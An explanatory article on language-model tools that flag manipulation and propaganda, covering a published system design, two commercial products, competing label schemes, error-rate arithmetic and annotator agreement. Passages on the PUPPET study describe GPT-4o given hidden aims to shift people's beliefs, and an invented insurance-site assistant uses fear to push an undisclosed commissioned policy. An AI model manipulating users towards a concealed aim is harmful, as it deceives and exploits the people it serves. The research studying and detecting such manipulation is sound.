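# Language models that flag manipulation: how reliable they are and who controls their definitions

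## How language models are used to flag manipulation

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns in a very large body of text and can use them to continue, answer or classify new text. A flagging model is a language model that marks text as manipulative, fallacious or propagandistic. Teachers, editors and students of propaganda have long done this by hand, pointing out sentences that use fear, insults or false choices instead of reasons. Browser extensions and news sites now do it automatically for articles, social media posts and video transcripts.

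The model usually marks a span, the exact stretch of text at issue, and labels it with a technique, a rhetorical device such as loaded language or appeal to fear. Many tools add a percentage and a one-line reason. The techniques the model can choose from, with their definitions, make up its label scheme. People disagree about what manipulation is and what belongs in a label scheme, but every tool needs one before it can flag anything.

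Here is an invented news item from an invented town:

> The Harwick council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street library. Mayor Dana Orr called the vote "a betrayal of every child in this town." A county report found last year that closing libraries makes reading scores collapse. Either the council reverses itself this month or Harwick gives up on its children.

A flagging model might leave the first sentence unflagged, mark "a betrayal of every child in this town" as loaded language, mark "makes reading scores collapse" as exaggeration, and mark the whole last sentence as a false dilemma, which some schemes call a black-and-white fallacy. The loaded-language flag is awkward because "betrayal" is the mayor's word, and the reporter only quoted it.

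### From text to flag in five steps

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest public outline of how such a system could work. It describes "rhetoric highlighting", software that runs wherever people read or write and underlines questionable rhetorical moves as they come up.

The system would begin by splitting the text into claims, including those that the writer only implies. The Harwick item has three explicit factual claims (the vote, the mayor's remark, the report's finding) and at least one implied claim, that the council has no third option. Next, the system would fetch the relevant passages of any work the text cites, along with other background. Suppose the county report says that scores fell slightly in two of the five districts that closed a branch, and names no cause. A model with access to the report can show that the article misstates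 it, whereas a model with only the article could flag the word "collapse" as suspicious but couldn't check it against the report.

In the third step, classifiers look for particular kinds of rhetorical problem and place initial flags on the mayor's phrase, the report and the final sentence. In the fourth, the system rates how much each problem matters. The misreported study should rank high, because the alarm in the last sentence rests on it, and the mayor's phrase should rank low. Finally, the system chooses which flags to show, based on how severe each problem is, how clearly it can explain the flag, and whether it has already made the same point several times in the piece. A sensible version might show two of the three flags. Forethought imagines light underlining for minor issues, colours for different kinds of manipulation, a short explanation when the reader hovers, and a way to hide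 whole categories. The same software could also warn writers before they publish.

The third step, which contains the classifier, is only part of the tool, and readers never interact with the classifier directly. Even with good classifiers, a system with a poor fifth step would bury the misquoted report under a dozen complaints about adjectives.

Forethought also estimated what this would cost. A person who spends two minutes on a page of 20 sentences reads 30 pages, or 600 sentences, in an hour. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, an hour of reading uses 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token). At December 2025 prices, that would cost a dollar or more, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars depending on the model. Forethought acknowledged that it had probably assumed too many calls and too many tokens per call.

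An hour of reading uses three million tokens, so anyone can update the estimate by multiplying the current price per million tokens by three. Forethought's lowest figure of $1 implies a price of about 33 cents per million. Elsewhere in the same document, Forethought assumes that high-quality models cost one to ten cents per 1,000 output tokens, which would make the hour cost $30 to $300. That range is probably too high for flagging, since much of the work is reading text, and providers generally charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

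Under Forethought's assumptions, checking a page of 20 sentences takes 100,000 tokens, which costs $1 at $10 per million tokens. If 10,000 people read the same marked-up page, the cost per reader is a hundredth of a cent. Sharing results this way lowers the cost per reader far more than any likely fall in prices would. Forethought therefore thought always-on flagging was too expensive for most individuals, but worthwhile for texts that are high-stakes or widely read.

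### Trained classifiers and instructed models

Developers can build the flagging step in two quite different ways, and the choice affects who can inspect or change the definitions later.

One way to flag manipulation is to train a small classifier. People first mark the techniques used in thousands of sentences by hand. Developers then run those sentences through the model and adjust its internal numbers to bring its scores closer to the human marks. After training, the classifier can score a new sentence for each technique. The last Harwick sentence might score 0.91 for false dilemma, 0.34 for appeal to fear and 0.02 for name-calling. Such a model is fast and costs little to run. However, its working definition of "false dilemma" is whatever the marked examples had in common, including any mistakes, and nobody can find that definition by inspecting the finished model.

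The other way is to give a general model written instructions. A developer sends the article to a large commercial model with a request such as "mark any sentence that presents two options as the only ones when others exist, quote the words, and explain". This needs no labelled examples, and anyone with access to the instructions can read the definition. *Fallacy Detector*, a browser extension, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to look for 15 kinds of fallacy and bias. Its maker advertises a fast mode that takes about 6 seconds and a more accurate one that takes about 17. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes an extension that researchers built on a general model, which identifies common fallacies in online text and poses questions meant to expose weak points in the argument.

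Suppose the editors of a tool decide that quoted speech should no longer count against an article. With an instructed model, they can add a line to the instruction, and the change takes effect within minutes. With a trained classifier, they have to relabel the examples and retrain it, or add a separate filter that removes quotations. The instructed model is therefore easier to correct, but also easier to alter without anyone noticing. It also depends on a provider that may update or retire the underlying model.

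The two approaches can overlap. Fine-tuning trains a general-purpose language model further on labelled examples, so a fine-tuned model can be large and can produce written reasons as well as scores.

### Two running products

Semblen, a company that analyses news and government communications, describes its system as a fine-tuned model. Its analysis pages don't name the underlying model or the people who labelled its training data. Each day it publishes a list of articles with the techniques it has flagged and the share of sentences flagged in each. In the 2 December 2026 edition of *The news, analyzed* (2026), Semblen flagged 29.6% of the sentences in a Zeteo article about Chuck Schumer's re-election as leader of the Senate Democrats, for loaded language, name-calling, appeal to fear and exaggeration. It flagged 4.5% of the sentences in Middle East Eye's article on the same vote. Semblen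 notes that Zeteo had updated its article since the analysis, so the percentage may not match the current text.

The spread can be much wider. On 20 November Semblen flagged 64.7% of the sentences in a Mother Jones piece arguing that Elon Musk's claim to be "not MAGA" was a self-interested rebrand, and 2.7% of those in a Deutsche Welle report on a summit in Shenzhen. Much of that gap must come from genre, since opinion writers try to persuade and reporters covering a summit mostly don't.

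The percentage is easy to misread in other ways. It gives every flagged sentence the same weight, so a stray adjective counts as much as a false choice. In the Harwick item, three of the four sentences are flagged, which gives 75%. Leaving out the mayor's quotation lowers this to 50%, although the article is the same. A single flag also changes the percentage more in a short text. Semblen's 2 December list gives 11.1% for TheBlaze's report of Warren Buffett's death, which is what one flagged sentence in nine would produce. The technique flagged was glittering generalities, meaning vague words of praise, which are hard to avoid in an obituary.

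Semblen's *America does not belong to those who hate it* (2026) analyses a two-sentence White House post, whose second sentence says that America belongs to those who love it. The model marked the first sentence as a black-and-white fallacy (60%), the phrase "those who hate it" as loaded language (55%) and the second sentence as glittering generalities (60%), and gave a one-line reason for each. On its pages about government posts, Semblen warns above the flags that findings may include quoted words, that the model "over-reads ceremonial language" such as tributes, and that readers should check each finding against the original. The daily news list shows an article's percentage with no such warning beside it.

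LogicLens, based in Kingston, Ontario, sells a browser extension and phone app that analyse whatever the user is reading or watching. Its home page, *Reasoning Checker for the Web*, advertises more than 80 categories, including missing context, fallacies, weak sourcing and positive traits such as neutral wording. In one demonstration, the tool flags the phrase "so-called misinformation" because "so-called" casts doubt without evidence, and suggests plainer wording.

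LogicLens also calls itself "stubbornly non-partisan" and says it designed its analysis to outperform general models like ChatGPT and trained experts. It gives no test results for either claim. The comparison with experts would also need explaining, because tests of this kind usually treat expert judgements as the correct answers, so a model can't score higher than the experts. Buyers have reason to treat both claims as advertising until LogicLens publishes tests that support them.

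LogicLens offers a free Chrome extension and paid plans at $49 to $109 a year. At Forethought's minimum of $1 per hour of reading, analysing an hour of reading a day would cost $365 a year. If the plans cover their costs, either LogicLens spends far less per sentence than Forethought assumed or its subscribers analyse only a small part of what they read.

### Fact-checking and detecting AI-written text

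LogicLens has changed how it describes its product's purpose. In *The Socrates in your Browser* (2025), the company distinguished itself from fact-checkers by writing, "We're not telling you what's true or false". In March 2026, the extension's entry in Google's store, *Logic Lens (BETA)*, still stated that it was not "the referee of truth". On its current home page, however, the company invites people to "fact check your feed" and promises sources for every factual verdict. The March 2026 store entry showed 29 users and disclosed that the extension handles their web history and the content of the pages they visit.

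Fact-checking and flagging manipulation are different jobs, even when one product does both. A fact-checker verifies whether the Harwick council really voted 6–3, while a flagging model assesses whether the last sentence gives the reader a fair picture of the choices. The model could flag that sentence even if every fact in the article were correct. A statement can also be false without being manipulative. LogicLens illustrates its fact-checking with a statement that the Great Wall of China is over 13,000 miles long and visible from space. The tool finds support for the length and a contradiction from NASA on the visibility, but neither claim is manipulative. Semblen separates the two jobs by putting fact-checks of government posts behind a different button, and it tells readers that a flagged technique does not make a statement false.

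The misreported county study falls under both headings. Finding the error requires checking the source, but it affects the reader as a rhetorical trick would, and Forethought's design includes misrepresented citations among the things to highlight. A tool that skips the second step of that design will miss this kind of manipulation unless the wording is lurid.

Detectors of AI-written text assess authorship. Pangram, one of the best known, is a classifier trained to tell human prose from machine prose. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), a plain-language account on the company's own site, calls this task "a problem of author identification". Authorship has little bearing on manipulation. The dilemma in the Harwick item would be false whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

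In August 2026 Pangram classed a Wall Street Journal op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. His editor defended the piece as his genuine opinion. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, built a detector to assess whether the ideas in a text came from a person or a machine, the point the editor had raised. It scored the op-ed's ideas as 98.3% likely to be AI-generated, above its 86.3% threshold for flagging. There are now separate tools for detecting AI-generated wording and AI-generated ideas, but neither assesses whether the op-ed argues fairly.

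### Thresholds and error rates

The 86.3% in that example is a decision threshold: the score at or above which a tool raises a flag. Flagging models that produce scores need one too, and moving it can transform what readers see. Semblen's *Thumos is the fire of passion, strength, courage, and pride* (2026) gives seven techniques for a short State Department post and its video, with percentages from 40% to 70%. A threshold of 50% would leave five of them. At 60% only glittering generalities and appeal to fear would remain, and at 70% only glittering generalities. The text of the post is the same each time. (One of the five flags at 50% or above is for repetition, on the ground that "the will to" occurs three times. It occurs twice; the first phrase in the series is "their will to". The stated reasons need checking as well as the labels.)

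A tester judges a threshold by comparing the model's flags with the right answers on a set of texts. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 sentences, 100 of which deserve a flag.

| | Model flags it | Model leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deserves a flag | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not deserve a flag | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag: 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that receive one: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of items not deserving a flag that receive one anyway: 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

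F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 73% here. It is always closer to the lower of the two when they differ. A model that flagged all 1,000 sentences would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, giving an F1 of 18%.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but causes the model to miss more of the sentences it should flag. Suppose a stricter setting yields 60 flags, 54 of them correct. Precision rises to 90% and the false-positive rate falls below 1%, but the model now misses 46 of the 100 sentences it should flag, and F1 falls to 68%. A newspaper that prints flags beside its rivals' articles might still prefer the strict setting, while an analyst who reads every flag before acting on it might prefer the looser one.

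A third of the flags in the table are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 4.4%. Sentences that deserve no flag outnumber the others nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. The rarer manipulation is, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If only 10 sentences in 1,000 deserved a flag and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 8 of them and about 44 that didn't deserve it, and precision would drop to about 15%. A vendor that quotes only a false-positive rate leaves out precision, the figure a reader most needs.

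Real classifiers show the same pattern. In *Better AI code comment detector*, the blogger kqr (2026) published error rates for a small classifier that separates AI-written comments from human ones, a different task that involves the same arithmetic. It catches 80% of the AI-written comments and wrongly flags 27% of the human ones. About three in four flags would be right if AI wrote half of all comments, but only about one in four would be right if it wrote a tenth of them. Where the classifier is at least 80% confident, kqr puts the risk of a false positive at 5%. Its confidence scores can be read as probabilities because kqr checked them against known answers and found that they matched how often the classifier was right. Semblen reports no such check on its analysis pages, so readers have no grounds for assuming that six in ten flags marked "60%" are correct.

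Someone must decide which sentences deserve a flag before any of these measures can be calculated. Human judges usually do this, and they often disagree. Researchers measure how far they agree with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1. In the Harwick item, a judge who counts quoted speech would approve all three flags, giving the model a precision of 100%, while a judge who exempts it would approve two, giving 67%.

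## Deciding what counts as manipulation

The two judges in the Harwick example disagree about one rule, whether quoted speech counts. A label scheme contains dozens of such rules, and its makers settle them before the model labels any text. A model whose scheme has no label for a false dilemma won't report one, however capable it is. A model can also get high precision and recall scores against definitions that most readers would reject.

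### Lists of propaganda techniques

Most of the lists in use derive from the work of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which taught Americans to recognise propaganda in the late 1930s. As Jose and Greenstadt (2024) recount in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, the institute's 1939 book on the speeches of Father Coughlin, a radio priest, set out seven devices, including name-calling and bandwagon (urging people to join in because everyone else has).

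There is no agreed number of propaganda techniques. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, found seven in a 1939 source, at least 24 in a book from 2000 and 67 on Wikipedia. They were running a competition for research teams, so they needed labels that paid annotators could apply and models could learn. They cut their previous year's list from 18 techniques to 14, mainly because some were too rare to give the competing models enough examples. Straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's claim), red herring (bringing in something irrelevant) and whataboutism (answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy) became one label. A tool that uses these labels therefore can't distinguish between distorting an opponent's view and changing the subject. Bandwagon and comparisons to Hitler were also combined, and intentional vagueness was dropped because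 it didn't fit under any other label.

Jose and Greenstadt cut the 18 techniques to six: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, exaggeration or minimisation, and flag-waving, which is an appeal to national or group pride. They wanted to save time and money and preferred techniques that were common and emotional. The cut was reasonable for an experiment, but it removed every label for faulty reasoning.

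A team at several universities and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced the 23-label list. In *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) kept the 18 earlier labels and added appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation (smears), appeal to values, appeal to time (the moment to act has come) and consequential oversimplification (the slippery slope). They sorted all 23 into six groups: attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act, and manipulative wording. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) mentions two other lists, one of 22 techniques for memes and one of 11 manipulation techniques for Polish disinformation.

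Here is one reasonable way to apply the three lists to the Harwick item:

| Harwick item | 6 labels | 14 labels | 23 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a betrayal of every child in this town" | Loaded language | Loaded language | Loaded language, questioning the reputation |
| "makes reading scores collapse" | Exaggeration | Exaggeration, causal oversimplification | Exaggeration, causal oversimplification |
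| "Either the council reverses itself..." | Appeal to fear | Black-and-white fallacy, appeal to fear | False dilemma, appeal to fear |
| Omission: the county report named no cause | No label | No label | No label |

The bottom row is the same in every column by design. Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that a person can judge from the article alone. They gave card stacking, which means selecting facts that favour one side, as an example of what this rule excludes, because spotting it requires comparing several sources. The 23-label list also omits it.

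Longer lists of labels also add less than you would expect from their length. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) applied the 23-label list to about 48,000 Arabic and English texts. The three most common techniques alone covered 67.0% of the English texts that contained any technique, and 94.8% of the Arabic ones.

### Fallacy lists and schemes for conversation

Fallacy lists come from logic, where Aristotle catalogued thirteen fallacies, and they cover errors of argument. A slogan or an insult without an argument is therefore not a fallacy, though every propaganda list above would cover the insult. The two kinds of list still overlap a good deal because the makers of the propaganda lists took several definitions from writers on argument. Piskorski and colleagues describe one collection of about 1,300 arguments marked with five fallacies, including irrelevant authority.

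The lists also differ on appeals to authority. A logician objects to such an appeal when the authority has no standing on the subject. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this distinction in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, the handbook for people applying the 23 labels, but they tell annotators to label both kinds. Their examples include Serena Williams on foreign policy and the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins on evolution. Naming a source counts only if the text relies on the source's standing. They also tell annotators to label a smear whether or not it is true. One of the handbook's examples of an appeal to values is a French sentence calling Vladimir Putin's offensive unacceptable under international law.

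All of this is acceptable if the list describes persuasion, and persuasion is all the handbook's title mentions. But the labels cause problems when someone else uses them to judge texts. In *ProBel*, a text is propagandistic if it contains at least one of the 23 techniques. Annotators who combined that rule with the Commission's handbook would have to call a text propagandistic because it relied on the right expert.

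Schemes for conversation have a different unit. One speaker works on one listener over several turns, and a sentence that looks harmless alone may be the fourth reminder of a favour. Researchers have drawn their examples from film scripts, reality television, courtrooms and chatbots. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, compare these collections and add a scheme of their own, PUPPET, for conversations between people and AI assistants. The team, from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, lists 17 tactics in three families:

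- Emotional levers: fear, guilt, shame, flattery, anger, hope, pity and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions).
- Attention levers: defaults, framing as a gain or loss, scarcity, and a small first request that prepares the way for a larger one.
- Social levers: status threats, authority, popularity, group loyalty and borrowed prestige.

The news lists include fear, authority, popularity and group loyalty. They have no separate labels for guilt and flattery, presumably because those two work best on a listener the speaker knows something about.

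Labels can also describe the harm done. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 401 chatbot examples into seven kinds of harm, including emotional, economic and physical harm and the loss of autonomy. Under that scheme, the same guilt-tripping tactic can get different labels depending on whether it makes someone lose money or lose sleep.

### From technique to manipulation

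Suppose the town of Harwick sends this message to every phone on Mill Street: "The river will reach your house by nine tonight. People who stay may drown. Leave now." The forecast is correct. Da San Martino and colleagues define an appeal to fear as building support for an idea by instilling anxiety or panic about the alternative, which this message does. The Commission's handbook is stricter and counts frightening words only if they support a conclusion. Here they support leaving, so the warning still counts as an appeal to fear.

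Suppose the water company writes: "Tests in March, April and May found lead levels within the legal limit." That is also true, but the company has left out June, when the water failed its tests. The sentence contains no emotive word, false choice or attack on anyone. None of the 23 labels fits it, so a model that applied the list perfectly would pass this misleading message even though it would flag the honest one.

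Something beyond technique must separate the two, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Robert Noggle's entry on manipulation in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* sorts the main accounts into three groups. On one account, manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people believe or do without engaging their ability to weigh reasons, as when a website preselects the most expensive option. But many manipulators do engage their targets' reasoning. The false dilemma in the Harwick article, for example, works only on readers who follow the argument from two options to one.

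Trickery accounts handle that case better. In Noggle's 1996 account, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. For example, belief should fit the evidence and fear should fit the danger. The flood warning is not manipulative by that test, because the danger is real. The water notice is manipulative if the company left out June to mislead people.

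Pressure accounts of manipulation are based on cases like nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which push people without quite forcing them. Such pressure is often open, and the target may believe nothing false, so it is hard to explain if manipulation is defined as trickery. A guilt trip could count as trickery if the guilt is undeserved, but people can also exploit guilt that is deserved.

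Depending on the account of manipulation, a flagging model would need evidence of how the reader's mind changed, what the facts are, or what the reader would lose by refusing. The words it marks rarely contain this evidence. Readers can therefore use a technique label to find passages to examine, but they need more evidence to judge a passage manipulative.

PUPPET separates description from moral judgement, and its identification stage covers only whether an influence is manipulation. Shen and colleagues start from Noggle's idea of covert influence that bypasses reason, and add work by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum on hidden influence online. They look for three features: a concealed aim, the exploitation of a weakness, and tailoring to the individual. An influence needn't have all three to count, so the scheme can cover open guilt trips, but it has no clear cut-off for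 what is manipulation.

In the evaluation stage, Shen and colleagues consider whether the manipulation is wrong, based on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is, whether the person can undo the result, and how much more power the manipulator has. Suppose a lonely man asks a chatbot for advice. If its maker secretly wants him to depend on it, the chatbot might offer to be the one place he comes to. If its maker secretly wants him to see more of his friends, it might steer him towards them. Both conversations could count as manipulation because the aims are hidden, but the second is much easier to defend. A tool that labels a conversation "manipulative" without separating the two stages implies wrongdoing even when it has only described what happened.

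Shen and colleagues also tested whether detecting tactics predicts how much people change their minds. They had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief. The team then used GPT-4o to run detection prompts from earlier research on all the conversations. The results from prompts for detecting manipulation and unethical tactics had almost no correlation with the size of the shift (between −0.02 and 0.04). A simple rating of overall persuasiveness had the highest correlation, at only 0.14.

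A newer scoring model might do better. Belief change is also an odd outcome for judging a manipulation detector, because people also change their minds when they learn something true. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a count of flagged tactics as a measure of influence.

### Labelling by intent

One way to account for intention is to build it into the labels, as Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues did in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026). Five annotators read 300 English tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine and described the purpose of each in their own words. GPT-4 grouped the descriptions, and the annotators refined the groups in discussion. They ended with 17 specific labels under five broad aims: distort reality and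 rewrite the past, shift blame and justify aggression, delegitimise the opponent, manufacture consent and identity, and confuse and distract.

The scheme covers some of the manipulation that the technique lists miss. One label is for cool, analytical justifications of aggression, which may contain no emotive words, and another is for cherry-picked history. But the scheme also reflects the politics of its material. Its description of "anti-establishment / anti-globalist framing" includes criticism of NATO, the EU and the UN, so a tool that applied it literally to other material would flag ordinary dissent. The annotators were mostly early-career computer scientists from Germany and Ukraine, and Stähelin and colleagues acknowledge that choices in a scheme may encode cultural or political bias.

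They compared their labels with a technique-based scheme that Sahitaj and colleagues published in 2025. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, annotators reached 0.309 with the intent labels and 0.594 with the technique labels. Both schemes have 17 labels plus one for "not propaganda", so the number of labels can't explain the gap. But the two schemes were tested on different propaganda tweets, which may account for part of it.

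Stähelin and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to tweets that fit several intentions. One sarcastic tweet asked whether Nazis become acceptable when they kill Russians instead of Jews. Three of seven raters thought it delegitimised an opponent, two thought it shifted blame, and two thought it distorted reality. The recorded answer was "delegitimise the opponent", so a model that gave either of the other two answers was marked wrong.

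In a small check of PUPPET conversations, two annotators agreed more closely on the assistant's intent, meaning how far it had pursued a hidden aim, than on which tactic it had used. Rating one aim on a five-point scale is probably easier than choosing among 17 tactics.

The team then tested four fairly small models. For each scheme, it used 210 tweets for training, 90 for validation and 200 for the final test, half of them free of propaganda. The models sorted each tweet into one of six broad categories, including "not propaganda". They did this zero-shot, with instructions but no training examples, and again after fine-tuning. The table gives the weighted F1, an average in which common categories count for more, for the better of two prompting methods in each case.

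| Model | Intent, zero-shot | Intent, fine-tuned | Technique, zero-shot | Technique, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.379 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.623 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.554 | 0.562 | 0.439 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.536 | 0.630 | 0.554 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.483 | 0.685 | 0.519 | 0.661 |

Fine-tuning improved scores in all 16 combinations of model, scheme and prompting method, by 0.01 to 0.47. Before fine-tuning, the models tended to treat mentions of war and Nazis as propaganda, even in neutral reports. The prompting methods differed in whether the model named a specific label before choosing the broad category. After fine-tuning, naming the specific label first helped every model on the technique scheme but only GPT-4.1-nano on the intent scheme.

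Stähelin and colleagues write that scores were consistently higher on the technique scheme, but their results are more mixed. Weighted F1 was higher on the intent scheme in six of the 16 comparisons, including the best score overall, 0.685. Macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, was higher on the technique scheme in 15 of the 16. The models seem to have classified the common intent categories adequately and the rare ones poorly. Small differences in these scores are weak evidence because the test used only 200 tweets and a single split of the data.

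Stähelin and colleagues conclude from this that rich, intent-based schemes reflect real propaganda better, while simpler technique-based ones produce more consistent labels. They measured the consistency but have so far only argued for the better fit, and they acknowledge that the scheme's advantages beyond this dataset still need testing. Consistency probably matters more for a tool that prints labels beside other people's words, since a writer can fairly object to a label that another judge wouldn't have applied. An analyst tracking a wartime campaign, who reads every tweet anyway, may prefer the richer scheme.

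### One passage under three schemes

A Mill Street resident asks the assistant on an insurance comparison site whether she needs flood cover. It replies:

> Your street flooded in 2011 and 2019, and four families lost their homes. The river authority expects another flood within ten years. Without insurance, a flood could leave you with nothing. I would take out the Harwick Mutual policy.

Every factual statement is true, but the assistant does not mention that Harwick Mutual pays the site for each sale or that another insurer offers the same cover for less.

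The phrase "could leave you with nothing" is an appeal to fear under the 23-label list, because it supports a recommendation to buy. That one label makes the reply propagandistic under the *ProBel* rule. The river authority's forecast probably gets no label, since the reply only cites it as a source.

A checker working from a list of fallacies wouldn't flag the reply, because a real risk of flooding is a good reason to insure a house. The reply offers no argument for choosing Harwick Mutual over its competitors, but a missing argument isn't one of the usual fallacies.

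Under PUPPET, the reply is manipulative because the assistant uses the resident's fear and her street's history to serve the site's concealed aim. At the evaluation stage, the commission and the higher price count against the site, though less so if she can cancel the policy. If the site earned nothing from the sale and Harwick Mutual were the cheapest insurer, the same four sentences would be ordinary good advice under PUPPET, but the other two verdicts would not change.

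## Checking a model against human judges

The insurance assistant's reply got three verdicts because the three schemes define the problem differently. People who apply the same scheme to the same text also disagree. If careful judges confirm only a third of each other's flags, a model that confirms a third of one judge's flags may be doing as well as another person would. A tester therefore needs to know how often the judges agree before interpreting a model's score against their labels.

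### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two judges read the same 100 passages and decide whether each one is manipulative:

| | Second judge flags it | Second judge clears it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First judge flags it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First judge clears it | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 92 passages, so their raw agreement is 0.92. That sounds high, but both judges clear nearly everything, and two people who did that without reading would also agree on most passages. Chance-corrected statistics allow for this:

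corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A result of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the statistics differ in how they estimate chance.

To compute Cohen's kappa, the tester first calculates how often the judges would agree if each flagged passages at random but at their actual rate. Both flag 6% of passages, so by chance they would both flag a passage 0.4% of the time (0.06 × 0.06) and both clear it 88.4% of the time (0.94 × 0.94). Chance agreement is therefore 0.887. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

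The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for data in which one verdict is very common. Gwet assumed that judges guess only on hard passages, and that they guess little when nearly all the verdicts fall on one side. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of passages that the judges flag. Here that is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

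The same table therefore yields an agreement score of 0.29 or 0.91, depending on how much credit the judges get for agreeing on ordinary passages. The lower score is closer to what a reader of the manipulation flags would notice, because each judge confirms only two of the other's six flags. If the first judge's labels were treated as correct, the second judge's precision, recall and F1 would all be 33%.

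AC1 can also be high for someone who makes no judgments at all. Someone who cleared all 100 passages without reading them would get an AC1 of 0.94 against the first judge, higher than the second judge's, and a kappa of 0. Kappa's weakness is that it tends to fall when flags are rare. If the judges had agreed on 46 flags and 46 clearances and disagreed on the same eight passages, both statistics would be 0.84. Kappas from collections with very different shares of manipulation are therefore hard to compare.

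Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges, even if each labels only part of the material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) defines it as one minus the ratio of the disagreement within texts to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, or about 0.29, almost the same as kappa.

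All three statistics require a fixed list of items for the judges to rule on, and spans don't provide one. One judge might mark "a betrayal of every child in this town" in the Harwick item, while another marks only "betrayal". Gamma can be used in such cases. Software pairs the judges' spans to minimise the total mismatch in position and label, then divides that mismatch by the mismatch expected from randomly placed spans. Gamma is one minus this ratio. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) uses gamma rather than alpha because its spans vary in length and often overlap. It also reports a companion statistic that covers only the labels on the paired spans.

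### How far people agree

People agree best when they judge whole articles. In *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), three annotators judged 200 articles written by Meta's Llama 3.1. One annotator read all 200 and the others read half each. Kappa was 0.85 for one pair and 0.81 for the other. But the team had told Llama to write some articles with an extreme viewpoint and a passionate tone, and the rest neutrally, so most should have been easy to tell apart.

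Real news was harder to label. When the same three people labelled 500 published articles, kappa was 0.62 and 0.60 before they discussed their disagreements, and 0.87 and 0.84 afterwards. The later figures show that colleagues could reach a common view, but an outsider might not share it. Half of the 500 articles came from outlets that a media-rating site had listed as propagandistic. The annotators in the end labelled 346 articles as free of propaganda, so at least 96 of those came from the listed outlets. A tester who labelled articles by their outlet's reputation would have mislabelled all of the articles in that group.

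Agreement fell when the annotators counted individual techniques in the Llama articles. The kappas, which here give partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.30 for doubt (attacks on someone's credibility) to 0.78 for appeal to fear. These figures overstate agreement, since two people who each find three loaded phrases agree perfectly on the count even if they chose different phrases.

Annotators find it even harder to agree on spans. In the news corpus behind the SemEval competition, they began with a gamma of 0.30 to 0.34 for locating phrases and 0.24 to 0.28 for locating and labelling them, according to the original figures cited by Jose and colleagues. Da San Martino and colleagues report about 0.6 for the competition's version, and Kmainasi and colleagues report 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English in *ProBel*. These higher figures probably overstate how closely two independent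 readers would agree, because they compare each annotator with final labels that experienced reviewers settled using the annotators' own work.

In an unusually thorough study by Ramponi and colleagues, two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. The work took about 380 hours, or 16 minutes per post. The experts' final agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.62 for finding the spans of text that contained fallacies and 0.54 for labelling them.

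*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest agreement. Three annotators read 355 tweets that earlier researchers had classed as propaganda and chose the most important technique in each. Alpha was 0.12, and all three chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets. Agreement was low partly because the annotators had to pick one technique, and many of the tweets used several.

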